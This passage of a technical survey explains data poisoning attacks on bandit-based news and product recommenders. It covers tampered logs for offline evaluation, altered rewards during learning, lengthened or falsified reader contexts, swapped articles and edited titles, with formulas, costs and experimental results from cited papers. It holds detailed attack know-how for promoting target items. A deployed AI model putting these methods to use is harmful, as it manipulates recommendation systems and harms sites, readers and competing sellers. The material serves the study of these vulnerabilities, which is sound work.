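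More data doesn't help if the attacker alters the same share of it. With 9,999 showings of each article and 1,010 clicks added to B, replay estimates B's click rate at 20.1%, which is ten points too high even though the standard error is only 0.4 points.

A test on a log that the attacker couldn't reach would reveal the problem, since B would score about 10%. Sites don't always keep such a log. In their live comparison, Li and colleagues put visits with randomly chosen articles into one data set and used it both to update three bandits and to evaluate them offline. Anyone able to rewrite that data set could have corrupted both the training and the test.

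After the largest Yahoo attack, a policy that showed everyone the target article would appear to get nearly eight times the average click rate, which is implausibly high and should make an operator suspicious.

Replay would also make an attack seem to last more hours than it would on a live site. With 20 articles, the bandit learns from only a twentieth of the logged visits, while the stories age at their normal speed. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* calls this time acceleration.

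### Attacks on other offline tests

Replay is one form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Hospitals have a stronger reason than news sites to rely on it, because they can't try out a doubtful treatment policy on patients. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024), Lobo, Singh and colleagues attacked five such estimators on two simulated medical problems and three control problems. Their attacker wants a bad policy to pass the evaluation or a good one to fail it.

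The attacker computes how much a small change to each record would change the policy's estimated value, then changes the most influential records in the most damaging direction, keeping each change within a fixed limit. The method can alter rewards, but in the experiments it altered only the descriptions of the situation, which correspond to a bandit's contexts.

Lobo and colleagues report that corrupting 3% to 5% of these descriptions produced errors above 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in a task of driving a car up a hill. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The 3% to 5% figure is uncertain, because the table with these errors gives the share as 1.0, which by their definition would mean every record.

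Several of the estimators weight each logged sequence of actions by how much more likely the new policy was to take it than the old one. If the old policy's probabilities have to be estimated from the data, an attacker can make an ordinary action look rare, which gives its record a very large weight. Two estimators that divide by the sum of the weights were usually the most resistant to attack, with errors of at most about a quarter of one percent on the HIV task, but one of them had an error of 100% on the car task. Replay on randomly chosen articles avoids this weakness because the site knows that each article had the same chance of being chosen, so the recorded clicks are the easier target.

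Hosseini and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters the scoring model instead of the log can control all but the first few picks in an offline test. Their bandit has $K$ arms and runs for $T$ rounds on logged samples. Suppose the scoring model is linear, and the samples vary in every direction and have more than $(T-K)(K-1)$ dimensions. Then, for any sequence of picks the attacker wants after the first $K$, there is almost surely a change to the model that makes the bandit follow it. For five arms and 1,000 rounds, 3,981 dimensions are enough, far fewer than the number of pixels in an ordinary photograph. They add that analysts can mislead themselves in a similar way, without any attacker, by trying one metric after another on the same log.

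## What can an attacker do who alters rewards during learning?

The effect of one tampered batch fades as genuine clicks come in. An attacker who keeps access to the click stream can prevent this fading by altering each reward before the algorithm learns from it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes where such an attack could happen in a large service. One program picks the article, another matches the reader's response to that pick, and a third updates the policy. An attacker between these programs sees both the pick and the genuine reward.

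In round $t$, the algorithm picks arm $a_t$, the reader produces the reward $r_t$, and the attacker passes a changed value $\tilde r_t$ to the algorithm. Unlike an attacker who edits a finished log, this one has to choose each change immediately, without knowing who will visit next.

### What counts as success

Let $N(T)$ be the number of times the algorithm picks the target arm in $T$ rounds. The attack succeeds if

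$$N(T) = T - o(T) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}|\tilde r_t - r_t| = o(T),$$

where $o(T)$ stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than $T$. The share of visits on which the site shows something else then tends to zero, and so does the average change per visit. A total cost of $\sqrt T$, for example, is 1,000 over a million visits and 10,000 over a hundred million, so the cost per visit falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If all rewards are clicks, the cost is simply the number of flips.

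### Why the attacker lowers the rivals

In the Yahoo batch attack, every flip added a click to the target article. This would be a poor strategy during learning, because a successful attacker makes the site show the target on almost every visit and would have to keep adding clicks for as long as the attack lasts.

Jun and colleagues therefore leave the target's rewards alone and lower everyone else's. Suppose first that the attacker knows each arm's true expected reward $\mu_a$ and that the bandit ignores context. Whenever the algorithm picks an arm $a$ other than the target $t$, the attacker subtracts

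$$\max(\mu_a - \mu_t + \epsilon,\ 0).$$

Under the altered rewards, the target arm is best by at least $\epsilon$, so each pick of another arm adds at least $\epsilon$ to the algorithm's regret. Good algorithms for this setting keep their regret below $c\log T$ for some constant $c$, so they pick other arms at most $(c/\epsilon)\log T$ times. The attacker alters rewards only on those rounds, so the total change to the rewards also grows as $\log T$, and it is smaller when the algorithm's regret is lower.

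Take two articles with true click rates of 20% for A and 10% for B, and an attacker who wants B. The site uses the UCB rule from the paper, whose bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ for an arm with $n$ showings, with $\sigma = 1/2$ for rewards of 0 or 1. The attacker erases every click on A. The algorithm keeps the two UCB scores nearly equal, which gives these numbers at the expected click rates:

| Visits | Showings of A | Clicks erased | Share of visits altered |
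|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,917 | 383 | 0.38% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,788 | 558 | 0.056% |
| 10,000,000 | 3,492 | 698 | 0.007% |

When the number of visits grows tenfold, the attacker has to erase only about 25% to 45% more clicks. The attacker could create the same ten-point lead by adding clicks to B, but would have to raise B's recorded rate to 30%. That takes about 199,000 false clicks in the first million visits, compared with 558 erased clicks.

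### When the attacker doesn't know the click rates

An attacker can subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every option except the target, the one they want the algorithm to recommend. This makes the algorithm settle on the target only if the amount exceeds the largest gap in reward between any other option and the target. If the amount is too small, the algorithm settles on another option.

The attacker can do better by estimating the gaps, since the genuine rewards pass through the attacker's hands. Jun and colleagues use the margin

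$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 K n^2}{3\delta}}$$

for an arm with $n$ picks out of $K$ arms. With probability above $1-\delta$, every arm's average genuine reward stays within this margin of its true mean at all times. Against ε-greedy, the attacker lowers each rival's reward just enough to keep its recorded average at least $2\beta$ below the target's, with $\beta$ computed from the target's number of picks. Against UCB, the attacker adds a further fixed margin.

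In simulations with two arms, ε-greedy picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB picked the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. Those two exceptions are not directly comparable with the thousands in the table above, because the simulated rewards could take any value. One hugely negative reward can lower an arm's average so much that the algorithm doesn't return to it for millions of rounds. An attacker who can only erase clicks has to wait for evidence against an arm to build up. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

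Their attacks also depend on which algorithm the site runs. Liu and Shroff removed this requirement with an attack that subtracts

$$\max\bigl(\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_t + \beta(n_a) + \beta(n_t),\ 0\bigr)$$

from each rival's reward, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average genuine reward of arm $a$ so far and $n_a$ its number of picks. The subtraction is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap, and it shrinks towards the gap as data accumulate. They proved that the cost still grows only as $\log T$ against any algorithm with logarithmic regret. In their simulations it cost slightly more than the specialised attack on ε-greedy and much more than the one on UCB.

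The word "any" needs qualifying, because the subtraction changes over time and so the altered rewards don't come from a fixed distribution. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* that a regret guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't generally hold for changing ones, a problem their own attack avoids.

### Replacing the rivals' rewards with noise

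Garcelon and colleagues consider contextual bandits in which each arm has its own coefficient vector $\theta_a$, as in disjoint LinUCB. Their attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and replaces all other rewards with zero-mean random noise. The attacker doesn't need to know the reader's context, the coefficients or the algorithm.

The proof rests on the fact that the altered rewards still form an ordinary linear bandit problem. An expected reward of zero for every reader corresponds to $\theta_a = 0$, and the noise has the same distribution in every round. The algorithm's usual guarantee therefore applies, and its regret on the altered problem is at most some $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. If the target's true expected reward is positive for every reader, the target is now the best arm for all of them. Each pick of another arm loses at least

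$$\Delta = \min_x x^\top\theta_t,$$

so the algorithm makes at most $f(T)/\Delta$ such picks. True expected rewards are at most 1, which limits the average change on each of them, so the total cost is sublinear too.

The attack relies on the assumption that expected rewards are above 0 and no higher than 1. The upper limit bounds how much the attacker must alter the rewards, and the exclusion of zero ensures that the target wins. If some readers never click on the target, its expected reward for them is zero, the same as its rivals', and the algorithm has no basis for choosing it over them.

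A click rate barely above zero weakens the guarantee almost as much as a rate of zero. Suppose the regret over a million visits is at most 1,000. If the least interested readers click on the target 3% of the time, the bound allows about 33,000 showings of other articles. At 0.1%, it allows a million, one for every visit, so it guarantees nothing. The bound specific to LinUCB grows with the square of $\log T$ but is also proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

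Noise around zero includes negative values, which a click log can't contain, so an attacker on a news site would instead record no click for every rival article. The same argument works. Garcelon and colleagues consider the noise attack hard to detect in advertising, where very low rewards are normal. It seems easier to detect in a pool of 20 news articles, because 19 of them would appear to get no clicks at all. An article with a true click rate of 3% has only about a 0.2% chance of getting no clicks in 200 showings.

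They also tested an adaptive version, which extends Liu and Shroff's idea to contextual bandits. It computes a cautious estimate of the target's reward for the current reader, then subtracts enough from the rival's reward to bring it a chosen fraction below that estimate, but never subtracts more than 1.

### A million rounds on jokes and films

Garcelon and colleagues generated 40 random problems and ran four algorithms for a million rounds on each. The synthetic problems had ten arms and ten possible contexts of 30 numbers. Two other environments came from real ratings: Jester, with 40 jokes and 19,181 users, and MovieLens, with 3,794 films and 162,539 users. Rewards were continuous, with a little added noise. The table shows how often each algorithm picked the target arm, in per cent:

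| Algorithm | Synthetic, noise | Synthetic, adaptive | Jester, noise | Jester, adaptive | MovieLens, noise | MovieLens, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 99.6 | 99.6 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| ε-greedy | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 97.8 | 99.9 | 78.5 | 97.7 | 84.6 | 99.0 |
| Exp4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 |

Without an attack, the shares were between 9% and 11% on the synthetic data and at most 3% on the other two datasets. Garcelon and colleagues report shares on the synthetic data of over 97.8% for the noise attack and over 99.4% for the adaptive one, although the share for Exp4 is just under 99.4%. For the real ratings, they report more than 94.0% on average and more than 77.0% in the worst case, linear Thompson sampling on Jester.

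The adaptive attack probably does better because it subtracts a full point while its estimates are still uncertain. Rival arms then receive rewards below zero, so the algorithm learns to avoid them faster than it would if their rewards averaged zero.

A larger pool also means the attacker has to alter more rewards. On MovieLens, LinUCB spent about 68,000 rounds on films other than the target under the noise attack, but that is only 18 rounds per film. The total is high because the algorithm has to try thousands of films before it stops recommending them, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time.

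The Exp4 results depend on a set-up that favours the attacker. Exp4 learns which of several "experts" to follow, each of which recommends arms. In the test, one of the ten experts always recommended the target arm. The proof requires an expert that recommends the target nearly all the time, and a real site may not have one.

### Promoting an article to one group only

These attacks make the recommender show the target item to every reader. The attacker in the batch attack wanted to reach a particular kind of reader, which can be harder to do during learning.

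If students have the vector (1, 0) and pensioners (0, 1), the attacker can simply erase students' clicks on rival articles and leave pensioners' clicks alone. Adding a constant feature changes the vectors to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose that some readers are half of each, with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 1). The student's vector is then exactly twice the mixed reader's minus the pensioner's. If the site keeps showing a rival article A to mixed readers and pensioners, their genuine clicks determine A's estimate for students as well. The attacker can't hold that estimate down by altering only a few rewards, because the genuine clicks keep coming. The attacker would have to alter rewards in a constant share of all visits or push A off the page for mixed readers too.

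### When all articles share one coefficient vector

When articles share coefficients, genuine clicks can protect a rival in the same way. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* analyses a bandit in which each arm has a fixed vector $x_a$ and all arms share a coefficient vector $\theta$, so changing one arm's reward also changes the estimates for the others, possibly including the target's.

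Here is its main example, adapted to news and with the rewards divided by ten. Each article has two numerical features, its political leaning and its prominence, and both coefficients are 0.1.

| Article | Leaning | Prominence | True click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Right-leaning rival | 1 | 2 | 30% |
| Left-leaning rival | −1 | 2 | 10% |

If an attack succeeded with little tampering, the site would show the target almost all the time, with genuine rewards, and these would fix the prominence coefficient at 0.1. The attacker could still shift the leaning coefficient to any value $k$. The predicted rewards of the two rivals would then be $0.2 + k$ and $0.2 - k$. Their average is 0.2, so at least one rival would always have a predicted click rate of 20% or more, at least twice the target's, and the attack would fail.

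Without the left-leaning rival it can. Setting $k = -0.2$ lowers the right-leaning rival's prediction to zero and leaves the target at 10%.

With both rivals present, the target can win only if the prominence coefficient falls below zero. For that to happen, the target's own recorded rewards would have to average less than zero, and the attacker would have to change rewards by a total of more than 100,000 over a million visits. This is impossible if rewards can only be 0 or 1, because their average can't be negative.

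The general test looks for false coefficients $\theta'$ that leave the target's expected reward unchanged and put it ahead of every rival:

$$\max_{\theta',\,\epsilon}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_t^\top\theta' \ge \epsilon + x_a^\top\theta' \ \ (a \ne t), \qquad x_t^\top\theta' = x_t^\top\theta, \qquad \|\theta'\| \le 1.$$

If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the attacker can replace the rivals' rewards with ones generated as if $\theta'$ were the true parameter, and any algorithm with sublinear regret then settles on the target. If the largest $\epsilon$ is zero or negative, even standard LinUCB with a suitable regression penalty withstands every attack of sublinear cost.

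This protection fails if all article vectors have the same length and the target's click rate is positive, because the attacker can then choose a $\theta'$ that points straight along the target's vector. Each rival's predicted reward then equals the target's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is always lower. The two rivals in the example are not outranked this way only because their vectors are more than twice as long as the target's.

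### What this means for the two forms of LinUCB

In disjoint LinUCB, lowering a rival arm's rewards never lowers the target arm's estimated reward. The same is true of bandits without context, and *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* proves that these can always be attacked with little total change to the rewards.

The hybrid form doesn't offer the protection in the example either, because each article has its own coefficients as well as the shared ones. For any one article, Yahoo's shared term is a linear function of the reader's vector, so the article's own coefficients can cancel it exactly. The hybrid model can therefore exactly represent readers who never click on the rivals but click on the target as before, and an algorithm that keeps its regret low with such readers will settle on the target.

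The shared coefficients may still slow the attack, because erasing clicks on rival articles can also lower the target's estimate at first, until enough genuine clicks have raised the target's own coefficients. This effect could protect a site only if it scores all its articles with a single shared vector and no article-specific coefficients.

### Attacking without knowing the coefficients

The attacker in that example knew $\theta$. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* also gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't. For roughly the first $\sqrt T$ rounds, the attacker feeds the algorithm false rewards that make the target look best. The algorithm then shows the target, and the attacker records the real rewards. The attacker uses these to estimate whether an attack can succeed with a small total change to the rewards and, if so, which false coefficients to use for the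 remaining rounds.

Against LinUCB, the total amount by which the attacker must alter rewards grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. This is sublinear but much faster than logarithmic, so tenfold more visits require about 5.6 times as much alteration. The switch between stages also changes the distribution of rewards, which a site could test for. In addition, the method corrects the target's invented first-stage rewards through a single reward at the start of the second stage. With a million visits, that reward has to make up for nearly a thousand earlier ones, which is impossible when the reward is a click.

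The simulations used 30 arms, and the experimenters redrew each random problem until it met the test for being attackable. The results therefore confirm that the attack works on problems that meet the test, but don't show how often a real set of articles would be safe.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* also cautions that a site may still be vulnerable when one target fails the test, because an attacker who would accept any of several similar targets can search for one that passes. If a publisher wants any one of its five stories on the front page, the site is safe only if all five fail.

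Some services choose a set of items at once, such as a ranked list. For these, *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) found that an attacker who knows the reward distributions can sometimes succeed with small total changes to the rewards where an attacker who doesn't know them cannot. For the two-stage attacker, lacking this knowledge makes the attack harder but not impossible.

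### Algorithms built for hostile rewards

Some bandit algorithms do not assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. The best known is Exp3, which picks arms at random with probabilities that depend on past rewards. Its regret over $T$ rounds stays below about $\sqrt T$ for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, even one that an opponent chose in advance, so one might expect it to resist tampering.

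Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that Exp3's regret guarantee doesn't protect it from an attacker who alters rewards. Exp3 receives only the reward of the arm it picks, so running it under their attack is the same as running it on a problem where the altered rewards are the real ones, and its guarantee holds for those rewards. The attacker leaves the target arm's reward unchanged and gives every other arm the lowest possible reward, so Exp3 can meet its guarantee only by favouring the target.

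If the target's reward is always at least a positive $\rho$, and the algorithm's regret grows as $T^\alpha$, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most a constant times $T^\alpha/\rho$. Ma and Zhou also proved that no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm can always keep this total to a lower order than $T^\alpha$.

A single visit without a click breaks the condition on $\rho$. A modified attack handles such cases by adding a small, shrinking bonus to the target's reward. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the best choice of bonus guarantees the target a reward of at least $t^{-1/4}$ in round $t$, which is 0.1 at the ten-thousandth visit and about 0.03 at the millionth. The attack cost grows as $T^{3/4}$. If readers click on the target at a steady average rate, the simpler attack should still suffice, since the argument for it uses average rewards.

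In a test with two arms, the target's reward was always 0.5 and the other arm's was always 1. Exp3 picked the target in 1.5% of a million rounds without the attack and in 98.5% with it. The attacker's changes to the rewards totalled 3,670 over 100,000 rounds and 14,500 over a million. That is a fourfold increase, compared with less than 50% in the UCB example above. A variant of Exp3 designed to tolerate corrupted rewards still picked the target in 63.2% to 98.3% of rounds, depending on how much tampering it allowed for.

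Ma and Zhou also argue that low regret is the wrong protection to rely on. Suppose two sellers' products attract the same number of clicks, and a fair system would show each half the time. A seller who tricks the algorithm into always showing their own product causes no regret, because the site gets as many clicks as before, but the other seller loses every customer who would have come through the site.

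## What can be done by altering the reader's profile or the article shown?

An attacker who can't change rewards can falsify the reader's context or change which article is shown, so that the algorithm credits a genuine click to the wrong kind of reader or the wrong article. If the recommender learns from text, the attacker can also edit the articles.

### Making the reader's vector too long

Garcelon and colleagues showed that an attacker can mislead LinUCB just by lengthening context vectors. Their attacker sits between the readers and the site and knows the algorithm's current scores. The attacker intervenes only when the algorithm is about to pick a rival article, multiplying the reader's vector by a large factor $m$ before the algorithm receives it.

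The multiplication doesn't change the current pick, because it multiplies every article's score by the same number. The reader sees the rival article and clicks or doesn't, as usual. But the algorithm records the result against a vector that is $m$ times too long, so a normal reward looks small for such a large context. If the context is the single number 1, the click rate is 20% and $m$ is 20, the estimated coefficient changes as follows:

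$$\frac{0.20}{1} = 0.20 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{0.20}{20} = 0.01.$$

For the next reader whose vector arrives unaltered, the algorithm predicts a click rate of 1%.

Garcelon and colleagues set $m = 2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is a lower bound on the target's expected reward. Expected rewards are at most 1, so no rival's expected reward then appears to exceed $\nu/2$. The attacker has to know $\nu$, but an advertiser could estimate it from earlier campaigns for the same product.

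Lengthening a context vector also shrinks the exploration bonus, which false clicks can't do. In the earlier example, 99 students saw article A (20 clicks) and 99 saw article B (10 clicks). With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 2.358$, A scores 0.436 and B scores 0.336. When another student arrives, the attacker changes the vector from (1, 0) to (20, 0). This adds $20^2 = 400$ to an entry of $V_a$ that was 100, so one false record outweighs the 99 genuine ones. If the student doesn't click, A's estimate falls to 20/500 = 0.04 and its bonus to 0.105. B then leads for about 2,600 student visits, compared with about 660 if the student does click. Adding 11 false clicks to B kept it ahead for only five visits.

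A site can catch such a crude change if it knows what a valid vector looks like. Yahoo's vectors always end in 1 and their other five entries add up to 1, so a vector 20 times too long fails both checks. The guarantee that Garcelon and colleagues prove also requires genuine contexts to be no longer than $\nu L/2$, where $L$ is the greatest length the algorithm allows. When $\nu$ is 10%, that is $L/20$. The total change to the contexts then grows no faster than $(\log T)^3$. If contexts are longer, the attacker enlarges them only up to $L$. The proof no longer applies, but the attack still worked in their tests.

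In those tests, the attacker accepted any arm from a target set, a random 30% of all arms. The table shows how often each algorithm picked an arm from this set over a million rounds, in per cent, without and with the attack:

| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9 → 98.6 | 26.6 → 98.4 | 31.1 → 99.6 |
| ε-greedy | 25.7 → 89.7 | 25.9 → 99.9 | 31.8 → 99.9 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2 → 30.9 | 26.1 → 97.3 | 33.2 → 98.8 |

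The attack barely affected linear Thompson sampling on the synthetic data. The attacker has to predict each pick, and this algorithm picks partly at random. If the attacker lengthens the vector because it expects the algorithm to pick a rival, but the algorithm picks a target arm, the false record lowers the target's coefficients. Garcelon and colleagues suspect this happened, although the attack worked against the same algorithm on both sets of real ratings. ε-greedy also makes random picks, but far fewer. At the exploration rate from their reward experiments, about 2,000 of a million picks would be random.

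The aim was also easier to achieve than promoting a single article. On MovieLens, 30% of the arms is more than 1,100 films, and the algorithm picked one of them in almost a third of rounds even without an attack.

### Altering one reader's profile

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who has infected one reader's device with malware. The attacker can alter cookies or browsing history to change the context that the site computes for that reader, but can't alter anyone else's data. The attacker tries to find the smallest change to the context that gives the target article the highest UCB score.

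Such a change doesn't always exist. For each article, LinUCB has a confidence region, an ellipsoid of coefficient vectors that fit the data reasonably well. The article's UCB score for a context $x$ is the largest value of $x^\top\theta$ over all $\theta$ in this region. The attack is feasible if and only if the target article's region contains a point outside the convex hull of the rivals' regions, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points.

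If the target's region lies entirely inside the hull, every point in it is a weighted average of points from the rivals' regions. In any context, the target's score is therefore at most a weighted average of the rivals' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. If some point in the target's region lies outside the hull, a plane separates that point from the hull. A context vector perpendicular to the plane and pointing towards the target's side ranks the target first, and the attacker can make its lead as large as they want by lengthening the vector.

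For example, suppose the context measures interest in football and in cooking, and the site has so much data that each region has shrunk to a point. A football story has coefficients (0.3, 0), a recipe has (0, 0.3), and the target has (0.1, 0.1). The attack is feasible because the target doesn't lie on the line segment between the other two. The context (−1, −1), for instance, gives the target a score of −0.2 and both rivals −0.3. If the site adds a story that nobody clicks on, with coefficients (0, 0), the target becomes the average of its three rivals, so no context can put it first.

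The theorem allows any vector as a false profile, including (−1, −1), but a real site might not. If interests can't be negative, then for every valid reader in this example, either the football story or the recipe beats the target, even without the fourth story.

Finding the smallest change exactly is a slow, non-convex problem. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also tried a faster, relaxed version that ignores the target's exploration bonus. The target must then win on its estimated reward alone, while the rivals keep their bonuses. In the tests, the attacker controlled one of 100 possible contexts and promoted the arm with the lowest expected reward for it. Without an attack, the algorithms almost never picked that arm. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, in per cent:

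| Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, exact | 88.3 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| LinUCB, relaxed | 13.8 | 97.8 | 4.1 |
| ε-greedy, exact | 99.98 | 99.95 | 99.97 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, relaxed | 18.2 | 80.5 | 5.6 |

Garcelon and colleagues attribute the relaxed attack's success on Jester to geometry, because only 5% of the jokes have true coefficient vectors inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% of the films and 20% of the synthetic arms. But 5% and 8% are too close to explain success rates of 97.8% for jokes and 4.1% for films. The size of the film catalogue probably matters more. A million rounds give 3,794 films only about 260 records each, so the other films have wide confidence regions, whose convex hull easily covers the target's estimate.

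The attacker has to alter the profile on every visit, so the total amount of alteration grows in proportion to the number of visits. Someone with full control of a device could instead replace the page it displays, so the method is more useful to an attacker who can alter the cookies but not the page.

### Serving a different article from the one picked

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, change the article shown but not the reader's profile. The algorithm picks article A, the attacker serves another article in its place, and the algorithm credits the reader's response to A. All the recorded rewards are real responses, so on a news site they are always 0 or 1.

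If the algorithm picks the target, the attacker doesn't interfere. If it picks a rival, the attacker serves the target with probability $p$ and otherwise serves the article that this reader is least likely to click on. Let $\mu_t$ be the target's click rate for this reader, $\mu_w$ the rate of the worst article, and $\kappa$ a fraction that the attacker chooses. The attacker sets

$$p = \frac{(1-\kappa)\mu_t - \mu_w}{\mu_t - \mu_w},$$

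which gives every rival an apparent click rate of $(1-\kappa)\mu_t$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, a target at 10% and a worst article at 4%, $p$ is 2/3. All rivals then appear to have a click rate of 8%, even one that readers would really click on 20% of the time.

The mixture gives every rival exactly $(1-\kappa)$ times the target's coefficients, so the problem stays linear and the regret argument for the noise attack on rewards applies here too. Serving the worst article every time could lose this linearity, because the worst article can differ from reader to reader and the lowest of several linear functions is generally not linear.

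This attacker can only choose among the rewards that real articles earn. If the target is the worst article for some readers, the attacker has nothing worse to serve them. Liu and Lai therefore assume that $\mu_w \le (1-2\kappa)\mu_t$ for every reader. They prove that if the target can be the worst article, then for some sequences of readers no attack of this kind on LinUCB can succeed with few swaps. By contrast, Ma and colleagues always promoted the article with the lowest score. In simulations where the target was the worst arm for between 0.1% and 50% of contexts, the number of swaps rose in proportion to that share.

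Against LinUCB, the number of visits on which the attacker swaps the article grows at most as $(\log T)^2$ if the attacker knows every article's coefficients, and as $(\log T)^3$ if the attacker has to estimate them. The attacker's estimates can be more accurate than the site's, because the attacker knows which article each reader actually saw.

As with the reward attacks, low click rates weaken the guarantee. The bound for an attacker who knows the coefficients starts with the factor

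$$\frac{2d(K-1)}{(\kappa\gamma)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $K$ the number of articles and $\gamma$ the target's lowest click rate among all readers. For six features, ten articles, $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 3\%$, this factor alone is three million, so the bound promises nothing about the first million visits.

The tests had ten arms, six features and a million rounds, with noisy continuous rewards. The table shows how often each algorithm picked the target, in per cent:

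| Algorithm | Attacker's knowledge | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Knows the coefficients | 98.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| | Estimates them | 97.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| LinUCB | No attack | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| | Knows the coefficients | 98.1 | 91.2 | 96.9 |
| | Estimates them | 91.6 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | No attack | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
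| | Knows the coefficients | 98.1 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| | Estimates them | 91.8 | 86.3 | 82.5 |

The attacker swaps the article only when the algorithm picks a rival to the target, so the share of visits with a swapped article can be no larger than the share on which the algorithm picks a rival. That share reaches 17.5% for linear Thompson sampling on MovieLens. This is a lot of interference, although Liu and Lai found that the number of swaps grew more slowly than the number of rounds in every test. They also attacked an algorithm designed to withstand false rewards and contexts, and it too settled on the target.

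An attacker who can swap the article shown could display the target article on every visit. Misleading the algorithm makes most of those swaps unnecessary, because the site soon recommends the target on its own.

### Attacking a neural bandit from its choices alone

The attacks on contexts and picks described so far exploit the linear model. Telikani and Gandomi attacked neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network. Their attacker observes contexts and picks, but not the rewards or the network's parameters. It uses these observations to plan slight changes to the contexts in a limited number of rounds, 200 out of 5,000 in the standard test. The researchers report that the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks. On Yelp data, it succeeded in 53% to 79% of attempts, depending on the algorithm.

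The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage in this comparison because three came from work on linear bandits and the other two from work on image classifiers and graph networks. The regret figure is also hard to interpret. Each round can add at most 1 to the regret, so the 200 altered rounds account for at most 200 of the reported total of 673. The rest comes from the algorithm's ordinary mistakes and any lasting damage from the attack.

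This attacker also had a different aim, targeting whichever option looked worst in each round. The experiment shows that someone with little information can make a neural bandit choose badly, but not that they can promote one particular article. Randomness helped the defender here as well, since neural Thompson sampling consistently had lower regret under attack than the standard neural UCB algorithms.

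### Changing the text of articles

Many newer news recommenders work out a reader's tastes from the words in the articles the reader has clicked on, so changing those words changes what the recommender learns, even if the clicks stay the same. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) took words from the target article's title and substituted them for single words in the titles of articles that people had already read. After retraining, the recommender ranked the target higher, although its own text hadn't changed.

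Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three neural recommenders with data from Microsoft News, using up to 30 word replacements. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over readers of one divided by the target's position in the list. It rose from 0.187 to 0.291, from 0.152 to 0.290 and from 0.163 to 0.328. In the last case, the target moved from a typical position of about sixth to about third. Random replacements had little effect. A simple rule for choosing the words produced more than half of the improvement, so most of the danger doesn't depend on their elaborate search.

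The attacker in these tests didn't know which model the site used but had every reader's full click history and could edit any article. A publisher normally doesn't have those histories and can edit only its own stories. The recommenders tested also weren't bandits. Neither form of Yahoo's LinUCB used the words in titles, so changing a title would not have affected what it learned.

Sellers can more easily change the text describing their own products. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that rewritten descriptions significantly raised the ranking of target items in four recommenders on three data sets. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) poses a similar problem in which the attacker may change only a limited amount of each description.

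Small edits to a product's title may not be enough to manipulate recommenders built on large language models. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), synonyms, typing errors and extra punctuation had only a weak effect. Adding meaningful attributes, such as "waterproof" for a cosmetic, worked better. If the added attributes are true, it is hard to distinguish an attack from marketing.

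### What access each route needs

| Route | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthened contexts | Any reader's vector, before the pick | The algorithm's current scores and a lower bound on the target's reward |
| One infected device | One reader's vector, on every visit | All of the algorithm's parameters |
| Swapped articles | The article served, after the pick | Contexts, picks and rewards, but not necessarily the coefficients |
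| Neural bandit | Contexts in a limited number of rounds | Contexts and picks |
| Altered titles | Articles that people have already read | Every reader's click history |

Liu and Lai consider contexts the hardest part of the record to attack, because the attacker has to act before the algorithm picks an article. Swapping articles is easier, but still harder than changing rewards, since the attacker can't control how the reader responds.

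Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that intercepting all of a site's traffic may hardly be feasible, because authentication and encryption generally protect it. Someone inside the service could therefore lengthen contexts or swap articles more plausibly than an outsider could. Encryption doesn't help if the reader's own device is infected, because the profile is falsified before the device sends it. A seller can change a product's description without breaking into any system.

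## Can fake users do it without access to the site's records?

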